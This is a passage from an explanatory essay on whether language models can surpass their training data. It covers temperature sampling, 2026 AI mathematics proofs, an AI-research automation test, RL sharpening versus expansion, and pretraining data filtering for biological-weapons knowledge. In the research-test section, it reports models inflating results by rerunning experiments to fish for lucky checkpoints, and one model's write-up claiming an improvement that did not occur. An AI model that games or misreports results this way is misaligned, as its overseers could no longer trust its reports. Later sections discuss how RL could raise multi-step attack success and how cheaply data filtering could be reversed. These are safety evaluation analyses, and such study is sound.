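The two successful models outplayed their sources only when the researchers lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. If a model gives a move probability *p*, it plays that move at temperature τ with a probability proportional to

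*p*^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to the players making that move. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat its best source if all the sources contribute equally in every position, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Near a temperature of 0, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

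Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the best move, while the rest scatter evenly over four different mistakes. A model that predicts the players perfectly will play as follows:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose instead that 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it. At a temperature of 1, the model avoids the trap 40% of the time, but at a temperature close to 0 it falls into it every time. Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that few players make, but it also causes the model to always make the common ones.

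In the actual games, a lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the model gained mostly by avoiding occasional blunders.

It also suggests why the model trained on the strongest players did no better than they did. In common positions, these players' moves varied less than weaker players' moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If stronger players share their remaining weaknesses, a majority vote can't correct those weaknesses.

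A vote can also combine specialists. For example, one player might always find the best of ten moves in the opening but guess at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse. A model trained equally on both would give the best move a probability of 55% in either phase and every other move 5%. If it always picks the most likely move, it plays both phases perfectly, which neither player could do.

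In both cases, however, the best move was already the most common one in the data. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, and call the effect "just denoising of errors". A model trained on the writing of many careless chemists might become a careful chemist this way, but it would not discover a reaction that none of them had thought of.

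### Facts that no document states

Majority voting can't work if the right answer appears nowhere in the text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a language model can infer such an answer from clues spread over many training documents. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that gave the distances from an unnamed city to well-known ones. One distance places the city on a circle, and a second usually leaves two possible points, so identifying the city takes at least three. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and use this fact to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again in its prompt.

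Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks. Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers, *x* and *f*(*x*), could define *f* and calculate its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

The distances in the data together implied the city's location, and pretraining had supplied the geography. Still, a developer who deleted every sentence that named the city would not have removed the knowledge, which is why the paper studies the problem. The puzzles were easier than most real cases would be, because the fine-tuning data consisted of clues about one hidden fact. Clues to a dangerous technique would be scattered through an enormous amount of unrelated writing, and some might be missing or wrong.

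### Models trained on old texts

Testing whether a modern model could make a known scientific discovery for itself is hard, because the discovery is probably in its training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a way around this. Talkie is a "vintage" language model, meaning one trained only on historical text, in this case from before 1931, so researchers can test it against later history. For example, its developers measured how surprising newspaper accounts of events from different decades were to the model.

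The language model Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes a 2026 of steamships, railways and penny novels. This shows how much the training text shapes a model's predictions, but few people in 1930 would have forecast the world of 2026 any better.

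Scientific discovery is a better test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model whose training text ended in 1911 could have arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* mentions Hassabis in discussing whether talkie could make scientific discoveries, and also raises the question of whether it could learn a modern programming language.

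The data processing inequality helps identify which discoveries we could fairly expect from a model trained only on text up to 1930. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof needed no new observations, so the model could in principle find it. The model could also propose that a uranium nucleus might split when a neutron hits it, but it could not establish this, because the crucial experiments took place in 1938. It could only guess who would win the American presidential election of 1936.

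Talkie identifies Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937, so some later text must have got into its training data. The same problem could spoil a test of discovery, since a model that appeared to rediscover Turing's theorem might have been trained on a misdated book that describes it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because talkie is small and was trained on far less text than current models.

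### The mathematics of 2026

An unsolved problem avoids the difficulty of leaked answers, because nobody has written the answer down. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a straight line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A suitably rescaled grid does better, with

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

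pairs for some constant *C*. Because log log *n* keeps growing, the exponent sinks towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

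Erdős's grid is closely related to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more pairs of points at distance one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well but were surprised to see applied to points in a plane.

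The proof goes beyond denoising, because the literature contained no correct answer. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a majority vote would have given the wrong result. But the proof fits the moderate version of the claim about training environments, that every component skill must earn reward somewhere. The training text covered both number theory and geometry, and the model's achievement was to connect them.

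When the result appeared, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "the unique, interesting result produced autonomously by A.I. so far" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*). By October, OpenAI had released another 372 results, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even approximate answers better than those of known methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof uses a new and bizarre code, "some alien craziness", instead of either of the standard codes she expected.

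Her description makes it harder to see the results as mere combinations of what people had written. A defender of the moderate version could answer that training had rewarded the design of codes in general. That answer is convincing only if someone had named the component before the proof appeared.

In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI both proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation requires. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas have far more terms for larger tables, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a number of operations that grows only as a power of the table's width *n*. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

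Anthropic's proof establishes that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* above zero, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. Any power *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*), and for large enough tables *c* (log *n*)^(4/3) is greater than *k* log *n* whatever *k* is. No power of *n* is therefore enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

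Aaronson writes that both proofs appear to combine a difficult method of compression with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Diagonalization shows that a list is incomplete by building something that differs from every item on it. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, nevertheless considered the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article by Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in a Chinese science newspaper. In mathematics, at least, models have surpassed everyone whose writing they learned from.

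### What search, checking and reinforcement learning added

These models did more than predict text, and for some results a developer spent a great deal of computation on search. An OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of millions of dollars. They began on 1 September, and OpenAI announced the proof a week later.

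Search on this scale can turn a very small chance of success into a good one. If 10,000 independent attempts each had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But without a way to recognise the correct proof, a mathematician would have to look for it among thousands of wrong ones.

Software can now do the checking. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Claude model proved the conjecture and translated its proof into about 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Lean therefore removes the ceiling that Silver and Sutton attributed to human judgement. It only carries out a computation, which adds no information about the outside world but is enough in mathematics.

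Large-scale search was not always necessary. OpenAI says the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. Such models are usually trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but OpenAI's account doesn't compare the finished model with its base model, so how much each stage contributed is unclear.

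The results therefore show that a system which starts from human text can do better than the people who wrote that text, but not that pretraining alone would have been enough. A developer could test this by giving a base model the same problems, computation and proof checker, though a base model may be unable to use them without further training.

### Inventing a training method

AI research is a harder test, because a new idea has to work in an experiment as well as on paper. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a method for post-training language models. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO and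 had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a method that improved on a strong existing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying techniques it had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one.

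Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true score. Keeping the best of many attempts is sensible in mathematics, because a wrong proof will fail Lean's check every time, but in a noisy experiment it selects lucky runs.

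The models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score in the test by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original paper.

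*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about these case studies, notes that earlier tests showed progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

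Selection explains part of the contrast with mathematics. OpenAI chose which proofs to announce, whereas Epoch AI picked a single problem in advance and reported the failures. SDPO was also a published success, and the comparison leaves out the human researchers who looked for a better training method and didn't find one. A fairer comparison would give people who had never heard of SDPO the same task and processor time. The models in the main test were also weaker than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs, and Owen and Bye expect models from a year earlier to have done far worse.

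## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills the base model lacked

OpenAI's account of its unit distance proof leaves open how much reinforcement learning (RL) adds to pretraining. This is easier to study in smaller models, because researchers can test the same model before and after RL. Some researchers conclude that RL only *sharpens* a model, so that it reliably does what it could already do occasionally. Others conclude that RL can *expand* a model's abilities to problems the base model could not solve at all.

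If RL only makes the base model's existing skills more reliable, evaluators could in principle find out what the finished model will be able to do by giving the base model enough attempts. But if RL adds new skills, a dangerous ability could appear during RL that no test of the base model would have revealed.

### Counting problems solved in *k* attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it solves the problem at least once with probability

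1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Researchers don't know *p*, so they let the model make *n* attempts at each problem, count the correct ones, *c*, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. If one attempt out of four is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

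Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 50 problems. After RL, it solves 40 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 10.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 80% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 80% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 80% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 80% |

RL has made the model 36 times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both get 80 or more attempts. Researchers who see curves cross like this often treat the base model's curve as a limit. On this interpretation, training helped the model find solutions it could already produce but made it lose some others. A model can lose solutions because, once it learns to favour one method, it may stop trying the methods that a few problems need.

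Crossing curves don't prove that training added no skills. A model could learn to solve five problems its base model couldn't and lose the ability to solve ten others, and its curve would still end up below the base model's. To rule out such gains, researchers have to look for individual problems that only the trained model can solve.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the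 share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using *perplexity*, which is lower for text that a model is more likely to write. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options for each token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, like the base model's own typical solutions. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

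A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses, because a mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test, and the results followed the same pattern.

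The base model's network could still learn new abilities. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by *distillation*, that is, on solutions written by a stronger model. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Distillation had added abilities that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, had not.

These results fit all three versions of the claim about training environments. Pretraining and RL had both rewarded mathematics and programming, so the tests could not show whether a model can acquire an ability that was never rewarded. But the results suggest that pretraining determines most of what a model can do after RL, and that developers who control only the RL tasks have less control over its abilities than they might think.

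### A few changed words

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. However, the researchers had counted a problem as wrong after a single incorrect answer, and the base model answered these problems correctly 23.5% of the time on average. The result is good evidence that RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it doesn't show what RL does for problems that a base model almost never solves.

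Some of the measured improvement had little to do with mathematics. In another small model, a short period of RL mainly taught the model to format its answers as the automatic grader expected. Du and colleagues encouraged the same formatting in the base model by altering its internal activity, without training it. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL.

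Another 2,000 steps of training did more, raising the share of correct answers, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting can't explain this gain, but sharpening still may, because the score measures single attempts. Du and colleagues also cite ProRL (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model is able to solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more RL.

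*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the improvement from RL to a small share of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a four-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. These substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself.

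The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking something. When the researchers used a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait" at certain kinds of places, its pass@1 fell to 4.5%. They suggest that RL may have improved the model's ability to recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong.

At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the mixture of the two 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. RL had therefore taught the model some useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256. A developer who saw only the scores for the base and trained models could wrongly conclude that RL had only made the model faster.

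### Learning to combine skills

Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics so thoroughly that a solution is seldom entirely new to a base model. To test whether RL can add skills, researchers therefore invent tasks that the pretraining text is unlikely to contain, teach a model the component skills separately, and withhold some combinations from training.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that change a string of letters. If *f* reverses a string and *g* writes it twice, then *f*("cat") is "tac" and *g*(*f*("cat")) is "tactac". The model first learned each function separately. It then received RL on problems that combined two functions, with a reward only for the correct final string. The functions had uninformative names and the problems did not define them, so the model had to remember what each one did.

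After this training, the model could solve combinations it had not practised, including combinations of more than two functions. It also improved at Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, if it had already learned the game's basic skills. Training the model to predict the same data as text, without RL, had neither effect.

According to a third-party summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the model without RL training caught up when given more attempts at problems with one function and, to a lesser extent, two. On problems with three or more, the RL-trained model kept a significant lead even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found no new skills because they had tested models on tasks the base model already did well.

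RL on single functions made the model excellent at each function but did not teach it to combine them, so RL also had to reward at least some simple combinations. The strong version of the claim holds that a learner acquires abilities only at rewarded tasks. If every combination counts as a separate task, the model's success with three functions is evidence against that version. This success fits the moderate version if combining functions is itself one of the component skills.

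He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that models also needed to be rewarded for combining skills in tasks taken from programming. For example, a model might have to insert an item into a list, delete another, insert a third and then give the final list. Models trained on single operations often got better at those but improved little, if at all, on sequences, while models trained on sequences usually got better at both.

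Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that performs each operation correctly 97% of the time will get through 30 in a row only about 40% of the time. But He and colleagues found a much larger drop on a task that required working out several branches and merging the results. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but as the whole task got longer, the accuracy of those trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero.

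### Does the combination have to come first?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They taught a small model arithmetic with eleven numbers represented by arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a series of operations, and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result instead and had to find the starting number. The model could write its reasoning forwards from the start or backwards from the end.

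After RL, a model that had learned only forward reasoning solved 99.3% of the problems that asked for a result but only 11.0% of those that asked for a starting number, close to the 9.1% expected from guessing among eleven symbols. A model that had learned both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7% overall, mostly because RL taught it which method suited which problem. No new method appeared in any of the experiments.

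The researchers then linked several problems into a chain, with each answer feeding into the next problem. If the model had seen chains of two before RL, it learned through RL to solve chains of three to five. If it had seen no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' RL included some combinations of just two functions, which the model could sometimes get right, whereas here RL began with chains of at least three.

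Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also found that models learned from worked examples to combine skills before RL. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs that transform grids. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, but ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved the ability to combine steps but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

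Other experiments found that RL did extend what the base model could do. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model pretrained only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After RL, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models in Countdown learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to arrange them in unfamiliar ways. They learned expressions with two balanced halves, such as (8 − 2) × (5 + 1), before deeply nested ones. Expressions nested on the right, such as 8 − (2 × (5 + 1)), remained difficult.

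Whether RL teaches a model to combine skills may depend on the field as well as the training. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed when a problem required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had models write programs that simulate moving objects. After practising separately with rotating boxes and with moving boxes, the models succeeded 60–70% of the time on boxes that did both, up from nearly zero before RL.

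According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, the difference arises because a programmer can combine existing modules, while the mathematical problems require new steps of reasoning. When a simulation called for a qualitatively different approach, the models still scored near zero. The moderate version predicts that models will succeed at combining parts but fail at inventing them. This pattern offers little reassurance about computer security, since an exploit is also a program and its author can often reuse existing parts.

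### Tasks at the edge of a model's competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by controlling everything a model had learned. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses could not raise the scores.

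On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model had trained on. The base model could already solve these problems, so RL only made it solve them more reliably. The base model usually failed on problems with 11 to 14 operations but occasionally succeeded. RL on these problems raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not produce such gains.

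By this account, RL expands a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL tasks are difficult but not out of reach. That would explain why Yue and colleagues saw sharpening on mathematics and programming, which pretraining had covered well, while Yuan and colleagues saw expansion on a new task in which combinations of two functions could lead to combinations of three. If the account is right, developers could also extend a model's abilities in stages, each time training it on problems that its latest improvement has brought barely within reach.

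In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how much of a new setting a model must see in pretraining before RL can carry a skill into it. The problems in the new setting used the same arithmetic but described different things, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in a zoo. RL failed to carry the skill over when the new setting appeared in 0% or 0.1% of pretraining examples. When the simplest problems from that setting made up 1% of the examples, RL taught the model to solve even the hardest ones there, which required 20 operations.

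This supports the moderate version, because before RL the model needed some practice with the basic parts of the new setting but none with long problems there. Even one per cent of a training set of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens.

### Primitives and full solutions

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we can't tell whether RL creates new capabilities without first asking what the base model can already do. Her framework describes the base model's existing abilities with two measurements.

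*Full-solution support* is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest number of attempts that the developer can afford. The other measurement concerns the *primitives*, the component skills of a solution. An evaluator tests each one on its own, giving the model the right starting point and telling it which operation to perform. If the success rates are *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, then

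primitive coverage = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₘ)

Qu takes the lowest rate because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. The hypothetical exploit's four steps had success rates of 90%, 80%, 90% and 50%, so its primitive coverage would be 50%.

A model with high support and high coverage is in the *amplification* regime. RL should make its solutions more reliable, raising pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large *k* only a little. A model with high coverage and low support is *composition-limited*: it can perform every step but seldom combines them. RL may help if the model sometimes succeeds. Otherwise its developer has to supply examples of whole solutions, easier combinations or rewards for intermediate steps. A model with low support and low coverage is *acquisition-limited*, and probably has to learn the missing primitives before RL can help much.

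A model might also seem to solve a task reliably while lacking one of the primitives the task requires. Qu treats this as a reason to doubt the measurements. The model may have memorised the answers or solved the task another way, or the evaluator may have tested the primitive badly.

In this framework, an evaluator can test where a composition-limited model gets stuck by giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If the model succeeds much more often with this help, its difficulty is probably in choosing and linking the steps rather than in performing them.

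### Models that knew every step and still failed

Qu tested the framework on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. She used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. In the opposite order, the result is 82137. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

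Some models learned only F before RL, and others learned F and G separately. Some models in each group were then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Every model received the same RL, which gave a reward only if every step was correct. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL. The scores after RL are averages over three runs.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
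|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

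The models that had learned F and G separately could perform each almost perfectly, but before RL none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models still solved none after RL. They apparently never produced a correct solution during training, so RL had nothing to reinforce.

Gemma improved, even though it had seemed to be in the same position. Qu found in its training records that, before RL, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes seem to have been enough for RL to build on. An evaluator relying on the 150 test problems would have missed them.

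The rows with 100 combinations most clearly support the moderate version. All these models saw the same number of combined examples and received the same RL, but only those that had separately learned G improved. The models that improved had also received more training overall, which may explain part of the difference.

In several of these cases, RL did more than sharpen skills the model already had. It raised pass@64 from 53.3% to 97.1% for the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned both operations and seen 300 combinations. By Yue and colleagues' standard, RL expanded what the model can do, although 64 attempts is a fairly small number.

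Models that had learned only F and then seen 300 combinations sometimes solved whole problems, so they must have picked up some use of G from the combined examples. Yet they almost always failed when Qu tested them on G alone. This is a difficulty for the framework, because an evaluator who tested the primitives separately would have classified G as missing. Qu therefore says that her experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does.

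This is also a problem for testing the moderate version by checking a model's component skills one at a time. A model can fail a test of a component skill it has. It can also succeed on every component and still be unable to combine them, as happened with Qu's Qwen models, so a developer cannot infer that a dangerous ability is present just because all of its parts are. This finding is consistent with the moderate version, which says only that rewarded components are necessary.

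### How many attempts are enough?

Yue and colleagues point out that a program typing at random would eventually write every correct solution if it had unlimited attempts. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which a researcher can easily run. But any particular limit is a practical choice. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and RL raises its success rate to 90%. Its pass@256 on that problem rises from about 0.3% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem too, so RL would seem only to have sharpened an ability it already had.

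The difference between sharpening existing skills and adding new ones becomes less meaningful in long tasks. Suppose an attack has five steps, and RL raises a model's success rate on each step from 2% to 90%. Pass@256 on each step alone would show only sharpening. But if the steps succeed independently, the model's chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 3 in a billion to 59%. The base model would need more than 300 million attempts on average, so in practice RL has given the model an ability it did not have.

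An attacker who can check each step separately can repeat it until it works and then move on. The base model would then need about 50 attempts per step, or 250 in all. Evaluators who test a base model only on complete attacks could therefore greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could do with it.

Random guessing causes the opposite error. In the arithmetic task with eleven symbols, a model guessing at random would have a 99.8% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. A high pass@k is informative only if a lucky answer is very unlikely or if someone checks the reasoning. Working exploits are usually hard to produce by guessing, so this error matters less for them than for mathematics.

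All these experiments used small models by current standards, from 100 million to 32 billion parameters, and many used artificial tasks that involved only a few skills. Frontier developers can use much larger base models, train them for longer and give them a wider range of tasks. Larger models may occasionally solve more problems before RL, which would give RL more skills to make reliable. They can also attempt longer tasks, where small improvements at each step add up to a large change in what the model can complete. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce the new reasoning that they did not find. Their results are good evidence about the RL they tested, but they don't show a limit for models that spend hours using tools and learning from the results.

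## What happens when knowledge is removed from the training data

Researchers can directly test whether the training environment sets a limit by removing one subject from the pretraining text and checking whether related abilities still appear. Developers also use this technique, called *data filtering*, as a safety measure. In the test, researchers train one model on all the text and another of the same design on the filtered text. If the filtered model acquires the ability anyway, its general skills must have made up for the missing material. If it doesn't, the material was necessary, at least for a model of that size.

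### Removing knowledge about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They measured the effect safely with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that is harmless in itself.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks, which saves computation. A small classifier then examines the rest and keeps the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology texts. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

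O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the models evaluated each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on the remaining WMDP-Bio questions and at chance level on the second test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

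Further training can help show whether the knowledge was missing or only hidden. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Suppression apparently hid the knowledge, while filtering largely kept the models from learning it.

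This resistance is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

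The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They performed well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, where each prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. This fits the moderate version of the claim about training environments, because pretraining had still rewarded the models for reading and drawing conclusions, so they lacked only the facts. But the questions were designed to be easy enough for a non-expert to answer from the summary, so the test does not show that the models could have assembled a difficult plan from many sources.

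### Removing medicine word by word

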